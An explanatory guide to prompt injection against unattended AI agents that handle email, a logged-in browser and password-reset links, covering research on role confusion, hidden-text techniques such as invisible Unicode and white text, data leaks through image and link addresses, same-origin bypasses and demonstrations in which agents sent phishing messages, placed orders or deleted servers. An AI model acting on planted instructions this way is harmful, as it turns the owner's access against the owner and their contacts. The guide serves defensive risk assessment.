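# Prompt injection in unattended AI agents that have email, a browser and password-reset access

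## What prompt injection is and why an agent that reads email is exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An attacker writes text that ends up in the model's input and makes the model act against the wishes of the software's user or developer. The attacker doesn't need a password or a bug in the code. If the model reads someone's email, sending that person an email with a paragraph of such text may be enough.

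What an attacker gains from prompt injection depends on what the model can do. A successful attack on a translation service produces a bad translation, but an agent can do far more harm. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025). Tools are functions the agent can call, such as reading mail, sending mail or clicking in a browser.

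A hypothetical small firm has an agent that reads a mailbox receiving 150 messages a day. The agent works overnight in a browser with logged-in sessions, so websites accept the browser's requests as the firm's without asking for a password again. The agent's address is also the recovery address for 40 accounts, so when someone loses a password, these services restore access by emailing a link or code to that address. Some services also email a magic link, which signs in whoever opens it without a password. The agent runs unattended, which means nobody sees each action before it takes effect.

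### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An email agent can work the same way. For the firm, a night would go roughly like this:

1. The software around the model assembles a prompt, which is the text the model receives. The prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the owner's request, say to deal with the night's mail.
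2. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Here it requests the unread messages.
3. The software fetches the messages and adds their text to the end of the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, which chooses its next action from everything now in it. It might open a link, write a reply or fetch another message.
5. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer in place of a tool request.

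Bolin notes that one request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the model keeps no memory between calls, so the software resends the whole exchange each time. An email that the agent fetched at 1 a.m. is therefore normally still in the prompt at 3 a.m., when the agent is working on another task. Codex replaces the history with a condensed version when it grows too long. Images enter the prompt too. The software converts them, like words, into tokens, the numbered fragments that a model processes.

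The third step exposes the agent to strangers. The developer wrote the instructions and the owner wrote the request, but anyone who knows the email address could have written the messages. Such material is usually called untrusted content, which means anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or developer could have written.

### Why labels in the prompt are not a boundary

Developers mark each part of the prompt with a role, and Bolin lists four, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Many systems give tool results their own role, and model makers train their models to use these results as information without following instructions in them. But the role markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the model follows them only because it was trained to. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*,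 a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how strongly role markers affect a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. They then marked users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool results. The classifier still gave user text an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on which of four models they tested, and tool text never more than 20%, so the wording affected the classification more than the marker did.

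They also tested whether this confusion affects behaviour. They put one fixed command into web pages, framed in 212 different ways, and had an agent summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent carried out the command 2% of the time in the group where the command registered as least like a user's words, and 70% in the group where it registered as most like them.

The marker experiment tested four models of moderate size, 20 to 120 billion parameters, so its figures may not carry over to the largest commercial models. From these experiments and other people's results, Ye and colleagues infer that models that resist injections do so mainly because the attacks resemble ones they met in training. This may not hold for every model. If it is right, the firm's agent has decent protection against familiar wording and much less against new wording. An adaptive attacker, one who sees how a defence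 responds and changes the attack accordingly, will try new wording.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have seen a similar fault before. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Careless programmers built each command by pasting a visitor's input, such as a username, into a prepared line of SQL. A visitor who typed SQL instead of a name could add a command, and the database would run it.

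The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database fixes the command's structure before it receives the visitor's input, so the input can only fill the blank. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) credits this fixed structure, rather than better recognition of malicious input, with solving SQL injection.

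In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for a way to give language models instructions in one slot and data in another. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had both slots and that injections in the data slot still worked. In April 2023, Willison added a note saying the idea would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the then-current architecture of language models.

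Prompt injection is hard to prevent partly because English, unlike SQL, has no strict rules that settle what counts as a command. People also want an agent to act on what it reads. Much of a firm's legitimate mail consists of requests, such as to move an appointment or resend an invoice. An agent that let no email influence its actions would be safe from this attack but close to useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a workable rule would require finding the instructions inside the data and then deciding which of them the agent should follow, and no established policy covers that decision for agents.

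*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data in one shared representation without enforcing a separation between them. The proof covers only such models, and it doesn't rule out a defence that fails once in a million attempts, which the firm might happily accept. It also doesn't rule out safeguards elsewhere in the system. *Adaptive Evaluation* recommends that ordinary software around the model enforce the separation if the model cannot.

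*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary. Even a hard boundary would not give full protection, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, because false data can do harm without containing any instruction. For example, if the owner asks the agent to pay an emailed invoice that lists a fraudster's account number, the agent can follow only the owner's instructions and still send the money to the fraudster.

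David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection has become hazardous, because engineers who know SQL injection expect the same kind of fix and may build as if one were available. David C advises treating prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution, and designing the system around it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the model, as in most of the early public cases. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do so. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3, and users soon got it to post a threat against the president. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted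 he had no idea how to beat the attack reliably.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated the attack on a mock assistant with tools for reading email, sending email and looking up the owner's contacts. A single hostile message made the assistant forward the injection to those contacts, whose own assistants might then read it.

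Greshake and colleagues also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, through the web pages it read. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it accepted the same kind of text from a page. The attackers could give the model only a goal, such as getting the user's name, and it devised its own ways of persuading the user. These were demonstrations, and the mock assistant handled only prepared content, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. The paper warned that greater autonomy would make the problem worse.

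Two months later, Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, described a hypothetical attack on an email assistant. A developer had demonstrated a prototype that searched his email and sent replies on spoken command. Willison asked what it would do with a message that told it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to a stranger, then delete them along with the message itself. By default, nothing would stop the assistant from complying, and the deletions would remove much of the evidence.

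*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The emails carried a password-protected attachment aimed at the recipient and hidden text aimed at the recipient's AI assistant. If the person overlooked the message, the assistant's summary might present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda's sample looked like internal correspondence and had a trusted spam score. Barracuda also described an invoice email that contained hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task.

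Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino gives no count of successful attacks. The report does establish that a mailbox can already receive such mail. In both cases, a person still had to open the attachment or make the payment. The firm's agent has a browser, and at three in the morning it can act on a false summary without anyone checking it first.

Many people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, which is getting a model to break the safety rules its maker trained into it, for example by giving a recipe for napalm. Willison (2024), as reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* on the personal blog maxime.sh, uses "jailbreaking" for attacks on safety filters inside the model and "prompt injection" only for attacks on applications that join trusted text to untrusted text. Usage varies, and Ye and colleagues also include chat jailbreaks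 in which a user's message imitates a more privileged role.

A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot mostly embarrasses the company that made it, whereas prompt injection through a hostile email harms the agent's owner. A vendor's figures on jailbreaking are therefore of little use for judging the risk to the firm's mailbox.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

An agent that acts on an injection does so with its owner's powers. Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file,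 which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.

The compiler had the right to alter the billing file, although the customer did not. Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. A confused deputy is a program that someone gets to use its legitimate powers on their behalf when they don't have those powers themselves.

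Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate permission for each file, so that it could write a customer's debugging output using only that customer's rights. That works for a compiler because its code always shows which job it is doing. A language model has no such clear record of whose request it is carrying out, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". When the firm's agent sends a message or presses a button, the mail server and the website attribute the action to the firm, regardless of whose words prompted it. The individual steps may also look innocent. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that a combination of actions can harm an agent's owner even when the agent had permission to take each one.

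David C suggests a blunt way to size up the damage: imagine handing the attacker the agent's tools. For theft of data there is a more specific test. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out.

An agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out can read an attacker's text, collect the owner's secrets and deliver them to the attacker. Removing any one of these properties blocks this route to theft. The agent has nothing worth sending if it lacks private data, and the attacker can't give it instructions if it never reads untrusted content. The ability to send data out is the hardest to remove because Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image, as providing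 it.

The firm's agent meets all three conditions with email access alone. Its mailbox holds private correspondence and accepts mail from strangers, and the agent can send replies. Willison's 2025 example was an email with instructions for an assistant to forward password-reset messages and delete the originals. The trifecta is a test for leaks, but an agent can also do harm without leaking anything, for example by changing a supplier's bank details through a logged-in session.

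### What the owner has to decide

At 150 messages a day, the agent will read nearly 55,000 a year. Most will be harmless, but the owner cannot know in advance which are not. The owner has to choose whether to run the agent as it is, run it with less access or closer supervision, or not run it.

The choice depends partly on the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and partly on how much damage a single success would do. The owner has more control over the damage. A firm can move its 40 accounts to a different recovery address this afternoon, but it cannot retrain the model. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful, and past some point a person might as well read the mail. David C's test is whether the system can tolerate the remaining risk. If it cannot, this may be the wrong job for a language model.

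## Listing everything the agent reads and who can write to it

Before setting limits for an email agent, its owner needs to know what it reads, which is usually more than the mail itself. A single message to the example firm can contain a subject line, a quoted thread, a PDF, a calendar invitation, a logo and a link, and each may come from a different person. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes indirect prompt injection as a threat to applications with many data sources, such as Google's assistant, and notes that it may work without direct user input.

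### Drawing up the inventory

The developer's settings list the agent's tools, so the inventory can start there. For each tool, the owner writes down what it returns, field by field. The owner then compares this list with the agent's log from an ordinary night, because the log will also contain text that nobody planned for, such as the page behind a link. For each source, the owner asks:

- Who can write to it?
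- Does the agent read it without a request from the user?
- Does a person see the same text as the model?
- Will the agent read the text again later?

The list should state who can write to each part of a source. For example, an order system belongs to the firm, but customers type the delivery notes. If the agent reads a source unprompted, an attacker can choose when to reach the agent. If people and the model see different text, someone who checks a message may approve text they never saw. Malicious text that stays in storage remains dangerous long after it arrives.

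To test whether the model reads text that people can't see, the owner can send a test mailbox a message with a harmless sentence in white letters on a white background, then ask the agent what the message contains. If the agent repeats the sentence, the model is reading the hidden text. If it doesn't, the model may still read text hidden in other ways.

### Going through the sources

Anyone who has the address can send an email, and the firm's agent reads every one. The quoted thread under a message deserves the same suspicion as the message, because the sender can type anything there, including what looks like an earlier exchange with replies that the owner never wrote.

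Attachments come from the same people. A PDF can run to 40 pages, and with an unattended agent, probably no person opens it first. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, also warns that an attacker can put instructions in the description or agenda of a calendar invitation. An assistant may process these even if the employee does nothing with the invitation. Some calendars add invitations from strangers automatically, so the owner should check that setting.

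A website's owner writes most of its pages, but visitors write the comments, reviews and forum posts, and the agent receives all of it together. Anyone with editing rights can change a shared document, and so can anyone with the link if the firm has shared it that way. Margin comments, speaker notes and hidden spreadsheet rows may also reach the model.

Images can contain words that the model reads. Many also have alt text, a description for people who can't see the image. Browsers don't normally display this text.

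Owners are likely to overlook the output of other tools, because it comes from systems they trust. Clauday's *A One-Cent Transfer Can Hijack a Banking Agent* describes an injection in the memo field of a bank transfer. The attacker only had to send the victim one cent, and the agent read the memo in the account data. Outsiders can also write text into file names, invoice lines and order notes.

The agent's memory belongs on the list too. To help an agent remember things from one night to the next, developers have it write notes to a file, which the software adds to later prompts. Cyble's *AI Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) includes memory and context manipulation among the vulnerabilities specific to AI. Suppose an email on Monday gives false bank details for a supplier and the agent notes the new account number. On Thursday, the number enters the prompt without the email, the sender's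 name or any sign that a stranger supplied it. Deleting the email does not remove the note. The software can also carry false details forward without their source when it condenses a long history into a summary.

For the example firm, assume that the agent also uses a calendar, a document drive that some clients can edit, and a notes file. The inventory might then look like this:

| Source | Who can write to it | Does the agent read it unprompted? | Does a person see the same text? | Will the agent read it again? |
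|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email subjects and bodies | Anyone with the address | Yes, every night | Not always | Yes, when it searches old mail |
| Attachments | Anyone with the address | Yes, if it opens them to deal with the mail | Often nobody opens them | Yes, with the old mail |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone with the address, unless the calendar blocks strangers | Yes, when it checks appointments | Mostly, if someone opens the full description | Yes, until someone deletes the event |
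| Web pages | The site's owner and any outside contributors | When it follows a link | Not always | On the next visit |
| Comments and reviews | Often any visitor | Along with the page | Usually | On the next visit |
| Shared documents | Staff and some clients | When a task leads to them | Not always, because of notes and hidden rows | Yes |
| Images | Whoever made the email or page | Along with the email or page | Not always, because of faint text and alt text | Yes, if the email or page remains |
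| Outputs of other tools | Customers and payers, in some fields | Yes | Rarely, because few people read raw output | Yes, if the record remains |
| The agent's notes | The agent, drawing on every source above | Yes, at the start of each run | Only if someone opens the file | Yes, that is their purpose |

Outsiders can write at least part of every source in the table, but some sources are easier for an attacker to use than others. An attacker can send the agent an email, an invitation or a payment reference at any time, but text planted on a web page reaches the agent only if the attacker waits for it to visit or finds a way to send it there. The owner should update the table whenever the agent gets a new tool.

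### Why a model can read text that a person can't see

An email or web page reaches a computer as a file of text and layout commands. A person sees only the page that the mail program or browser draws from this file, but the software around an agent often takes the text straight from the file, including words the person can't see. A sender can hide words by giving them the same colour as the background, shrinking them to almost nothing or putting them in a comment, which is a note in the file that browsers don't display.

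Mascellino reports that Barracuda often found comments and invisible styling in its research on hidden instructions. It also found zero-width characters and text in Base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish to people but that software can decode.

Some characters are invisible even without styling. Microsoft (2026) explains that Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a largely abandoned set of characters that mirror the ordinary alphabet. Most fonts don't draw them, so an email can contain a whole sentence that readers can't see but a model that receives the raw text can still process. Microsoft built a search for these characters in email, but at first it kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag emojis for England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. Apart from those emojis, the characters are rare in ordinary mail, so they are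 a useful warning sign.

An agent that works only from screenshots gets roughly what a person would see. Many agents also receive the underlying text, so the owner has to find out which kind the firm has.

Removing hidden text would not make the remaining text safe. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a deception that used only a forged thread. Hiding an instruction also matters less when an agent runs unattended, because nobody is reading the mail and a visible instruction is as likely to go unnoticed as an invisible one. Hiding it helps the attacker mainly if someone looks at the message later.

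### Why a known sender does not make the content safe

Letting the agent act only on mail from people the firm knows keeps out much crude attack mail. But a sender's address shows at most where a message came from, and someone else may have written the text.

Attackers can send email from sources that filters trust. In the phishing email that Barracuda analysed, the "From" and "To" addresses were the same mailbox, and the message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge mail by reputation. Microsoft found a bulk phishing campaign that used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service, so its messages arrived with the technical credentials of ordinary marketing mail. Attackers also take over real accounts, and mail from a stolen account passes checks on the sender.

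An honest sender can deliver an injection without knowing it. For example, a supplier might forward a customer's complaint, a colleague might paste a paragraph from a website, or a document service might send a genuine notification that quotes a stranger's comment. The contacts who received the injection from Greshake and colleagues' mock assistant would have seen a familiar sender. The "who can write" column of the inventory should therefore name everyone whose words a source can contain, even if only one address sends it.

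### Injections found on web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the first large counts of injections on the public web. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) and produced 27,860 matches, which they reviewed partly one by one and partly in groups of similar cases. Many were tutorials or news stories about prompt injection, but the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

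That is about eight pages in a million. An agent that opened 200 random pages a night would open such a page about once every 20 months. But the firm's agent follows links in its mail, so an attacker can choose which page it opens by sending it a link.

To study the purposes of the injections, Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. An injection could count under more than one purpose. The largest group, 8,469, was meant to make the model produce garbage, such as a long run of random numbers. The study also counted 4,093 meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work from AI systems, 3,096 meant to expose visitors that were bots, and only 13 meant to extract secrets. Much of this is website owners trying to stop data collectors, and an agent that read one of these injections would be more likely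 to fail at its task than to steal from its owner.

Website operators placed 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. People who supplied content, such as job advertisements, to someone else's platform wrote about 18%. Comments and other visitor posts accounted for only 220 injections, but they were spread over 81 hosts, so an agent can encounter one on a site whose owner has done nothing wrong.

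The total probably overstates a browser agent's exposure, because about half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers. These are technical notes that a server sends ahead of a page, and an agent that reads only the page may never receive them. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages with injections in their ordinary content, about 5% of those injections were visible to a person. Hiding an injection can also make it easier for a model to detect. In laboratory tests, models followed injections more often when software had reduced the page to plain text, which removed the signs that the words were hidden.

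The count also leaves out most pages behind a login, where the firm's agent does much of its work, because Common Crawl has few of them. The search relied on known phrases, so it could miss injections in new wording or other languages. It also could not detect a site that shows AI agents a different page from the one everyone else sees.

Injections on the web tend to stay up. Khodayari and colleagues looked for year-old copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies they found already contained an injection. An agent that visits the same supplier's page every week could read the same injection about 50 times in a year.

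Google scanned Common Crawl too, and had to discard many educational pages. According to SecurityWeek, the remaining cases included pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search-engine manipulation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. A few tried to make an AI system send out private files, but Google "did not observe significant amounts of advanced attacks", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Google left social media for a separate study. Khodayari and colleagues report that Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but Google gave no estimate of how common they were across the web.

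### Injections found in email

Email has no public archive like Common Crawl, so the evidence comes from companies that filter mail. Most of them sell protection against the attacks they describe, so their warnings may be exaggerated, but their low figures are worth taking seriously.

Much of the hidden text in email isn't meant for agents. On 8 February 2026, Microsoft's search for invisible characters matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and the high volume lasted for about three months. Microsoft examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI system. The sender had inserted an invisible character into words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise them. Treating every match as a prompt injection would have produced millions of false reports.

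In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime described a related trick, in which phishing emails carried hidden passages from an Adidas newsletter or a romance novel. The passages contained no instructions. The attackers apparently hoped the harmless prose would lead an AI filter to classify the whole message as harmless. Bertiger and Wescott said this was the most frequent kind of injection they saw. They put the kind that makes headlines, in which text tells a model to do something forbidden, at less than 1%, but didn't give the total. They thought attacks on agents that manage mailboxes were mostly proofs of concept and would remain so until such agents became common.

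Five months later, Sublime observed a campaign aimed at such agents (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). On 22 October 2026, the sender emailed invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the target firm, added a forged reply chain and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. Most recipients were financial controllers. All of this was ordinary invoice fraud, which could fool a controller without any AI being involved.

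The emails also contained an instruction for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its PDF to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target's company. The instruction was written in invisible characters, inside text that the layout commands also hid. The attacker apparently hoped that the payments staff, or another agent, would treat the forwarded invoice as approved business. The example firm's agent might forward invoices to accounts several times a night, so the log entry would look normal.

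Sublime tried the message on several models. Some left the hidden text out of their summaries, some included it, and some flagged it as an injection and advised reporting the email. Trent mentions no case of a target's agent forwarding the invoice.

Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" injection to mean an attempt to make an agent take an action, and "indirect" injection to mean an attempt to mislead a security filter. In the more common usage, both are indirect.

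### Signs of a criminal market

Criminals have begun to sell tools for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint, another email security company, found sellers advertising them on underground forums. According to Underhill, some services that let buyers produce malicious emails and PDFs start at about $150 a month. Other tools were for calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint also documented tests of a PDF containing instructions for an agent to find spreadsheets and send them out.

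An advertisement doesn't prove that the product works. Proofpoint called the methods experimental and had not established that anyone was using them widely. But a working tool at that price would let people with no knowledge of language models try the attack on many mailboxes at once.

### Attempts and confirmed harm

There is much less evidence that injections have hurt anyone outside a laboratory than that people have attempted them. In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* reported a handful of confirmed victims. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen different cases of the hidden-prose trick in one week, but "we did not see it work".

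Reports from the web are similar. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* covers injections that the security company Palo Alto Networks observed in its internet data. Proofpoint cites one of them, a scam page with text meant to persuade an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, goes further and attributes financial losses to two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. But an AI system wrote the entry's summary, which names no victim and gives no amount, so it is weak evidence that anyone lost money.

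The true number of victims could be higher than the confirmed number. A firm may never learn why a payment went to the wrong account, especially if the agent deleted the message that caused it, and firms that do find out have little reason to publish it. The count may also be low partly because there are few targets. If Bertiger and Wescott are right that attackers are waiting for mailbox agents to become common, the low count is weak evidence that a firm installing one now will be safe.

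## Tracing what a hijacked agent could do with mail and a logged-in browser

An injection can only make the agent do what its tools allow, so the owner also needs a list of the actions it can take. The tool list in the developer's settings can understate these. A mail tool usually has separate functions for reading, sending and deleting. A browser tool may have only three or four functions, such as opening a web address, clicking and typing, but with these the agent can do nearly anything that the logged-in websites let the owner do. The owner therefore has to list the browser's actions site by site. The owner can check an entry by asking the agent to send a message or change an address in a test account and seeing whether it does.

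For the example firm, we assume the browser is logged in to the document drive, the order system and an online shop with a saved card.

| Action | Harm it allows | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail and files | Private text enters the prompt, and a later action can carry it out | There is nothing to undo until the text leaves, and no remedy afterwards |
| Send a message | A stranger receives confidential text, or clients receive a fraud in the firm's name | No, apart from a few seconds' grace in some mail programs |
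| Delete a message or record | The firm loses records, perhaps including evidence of the attack | Usually, from the bin or a backup, if someone notices in time |
| Open a page | Data leaves inside the address, and more untrusted content comes in | No |
| Fill in a form | A supplier's bank details or a delivery address changes | The entry, yes, but perhaps not a payment that relied on it |
| Share a file | An outsider can read the file and perhaps edit it | The firm can withdraw access, but it can't recall copies |
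| Buy | The firm pays for goods, which may go to the attacker | Often before dispatch, less often afterwards |
| Run code | Whatever the machine's permissions allow, from copying files to wiping them | Only as far as the backups go, and stolen data stays stolen |

A firm can't take back leaked data, but it can reverse most changes in its own systems for a while, so a forwarded contract is usually worse than a deleted one. However, Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports on demonstrations at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 in which Google's Gemini in Chrome deleted live servers from a user's cloud account and the assistant in Microsoft's Edge corrupted a whole database. A firm without a recent backup might never recover from either.

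### How data leaves through links and images

An agent that can only read email and web pages can still leak what it reads. To load a page, a browser sends the page's address to a server, and that address can contain other text, such as the terms a user typed into a search engine. If an agent puts a sentence from a private email into an address and opens it, whoever runs the server receives the sentence, even if the page that comes back is blank.

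Images can leak data in the same way. Many programs request an image from its address as soon as they display the text around it. Even an agent without a browser can leak data if its answer includes an image with private text in the address and the program displaying the answer loads it. A tool list may describe all of these requests as reading, even though they can also send data out.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes such a leak in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. The user asked for a summary of recent mail. The assistant collected the messages from the last hour, and an injection in one of them made it include an image in its answer, with text from the other messages in the image's web address. When the user's browser loaded the image, it sent that text to PromptArmor's researchers, who were playing the attacker. The user had not opened the malicious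 email and did not need to click anything. One answer leaked several complete emails with financial, legal and medical information, and another leaked parts of more than 40.

Superhuman had restricted which sites images could load from, but one approved site also stored text that visitors submitted. Mail could also leak without images, because the assistant could open web pages to answer questions, and an injection could make it open an address that contained private mail.

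PromptArmor, a security company, reported the first leak on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman acknowledged it that day and disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday. PromptArmor praised the speed of the response but reported further findings in January, and the last fixes came on 11 January 2026, more than five weeks after the first report.

Larger companies have had the same problem. In April 2026, PromptArmor told OpenAI that its Codex agent, when asked to sort email, could leak legal correspondence and financial plans through an image. OpenAI fixed the flaw. ChatGPT's deep research mode, which gathers information and writes reports, leaked Gmail data by opening a web address, according to the news site The Decoder. Radware, the security company that found that leak, said the main weakness was the agent's ability to run tools, not the language model.

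An agent's email can leak data even when it goes only to the data's owner. Willison describes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. The email could contain images from outside sites, and the data left when the user opened it. At the example firm, an injection that arrived at 1 a.m. might not leak anything until morning, when the owner opens the agent's report on the night.

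Vendors have tried to limit which web addresses their agents can use. Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, allowed its agent's answers to load images only from approved sites, but the list included an expired domain. Researchers registered it and received data about sales prospects. Anthropic built a page-fetching tool for Claude that can't open an address the model has made up, and Willison considered this the most protective of the tool's rules. Anthropic still advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that wasn't sensitive. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed it by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*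 (2026) reported a since-patched flaw in ChatGPT that let chat data out even with Lockdown Mode on.

Blocking one route for leaking data still helps, even if others remain. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Heinzelmann and Port found that the email program Shortwave effectively prevented leaks through images because its assistant didn't display them in its answers. Data could still leave if the user clicked a link or the assistant opened a page. Page opening was off by default and asked for confirmation, although users could turn the confirmation off. After their report in July 2025, Shortwave added a warning that shows the full address before a link opens. Such a warning does little when an agent runs unattended, because the most important route is then the agent's own ability to open pages.

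Researchers staged all of these leaks, and none of the reports identifies a customer who lost data. The leaks are still a good reason to distrust a read-only label. The label covers only which changes the agent can't make, so the owner has to find out separately where the agent can send web requests.

### Why an agent working across tabs weakens the separation between websites

Since the mid-1990s, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops code from one origin from reading what another origin displays in the same browser. An origin is the combination of protocol, site name and port number in an address, which usually means one website. Because of this policy, a person can keep a bank and a mailbox open beside a stranger's website without that website being able to read them.

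The same-origin policy still let a page make the browser send a request to another site, and the browser would attach the user's login to it. Attackers used this to change settings or place orders in the user's name, a technique known as cross-site request forgery. Websites responded by putting a secret value in their forms and rejecting requests that lacked it. A hostile page can't supply the value, because the policy keeps it from reading the form.

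A hijacked agent bypasses both protections. It reads the hostile page in one tab, opens the bank in another and fills in the genuine form, including the secret value. The browser doesn't block this because no code passes from one website to the other. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) explains that browsers with a built-in agent keep what the agent has seen on one site as context for what it does next, so the hostile text is still in the agent's prompt when it opens the bank's site.

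In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers and found that their designs varied widely. Four gave attackers ways around the same-origin policy, and the pair successfully attacked one, according to the University of Washington, where both work. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that an attacker first needs a working injection, so the result concerns what a hijacked agent can reach and doesn't estimate how often hijacking succeeds. It still gives the owner a reason to compare products before choosing one.

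Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. The security firm demonstrated data theft but named no products, because the affected vendors declined to coordinate with it on disclosure. Under a strict version of the policy, text from the mailbox could never influence what the agent does elsewhere. The agent then couldn't copy an order from an email into the order system, which may be why its owner wanted an agent.

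### Messages and a purchase through ChatGPT Atlas

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* shows what can happen when this separation fails. Zenity, which sells AI security, tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, and called it the most hardened such product it had tried. In its two demonstrations, the researchers planted a comment under a post on X, and the user made an ordinary request.

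In one case, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the post. The comment led Atlas to a site that Zenity had built. Atlas then opened the web version of WhatsApp, read the user's contact list and sent every contact a phishing message from the user's own account. Atlas had a standing instruction to ask the user before sending any message, but it sent these without asking.

In the other, a similar request led Atlas to Amazon, where it put goods in the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's code stopped it from pressing the final purchase button, and Zenity's researchers tried for a couple of days to get past that block and failed. The order still went through because the site offered another way to place it.

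The instruction to ask first depended on the model's judgement, which the injection changed. The block on the purchase button was a fixed rule in the software and still worked, but it covered only that button. To stop its agent from buying anything, the example firm has to account for every way the shop accepts an order.

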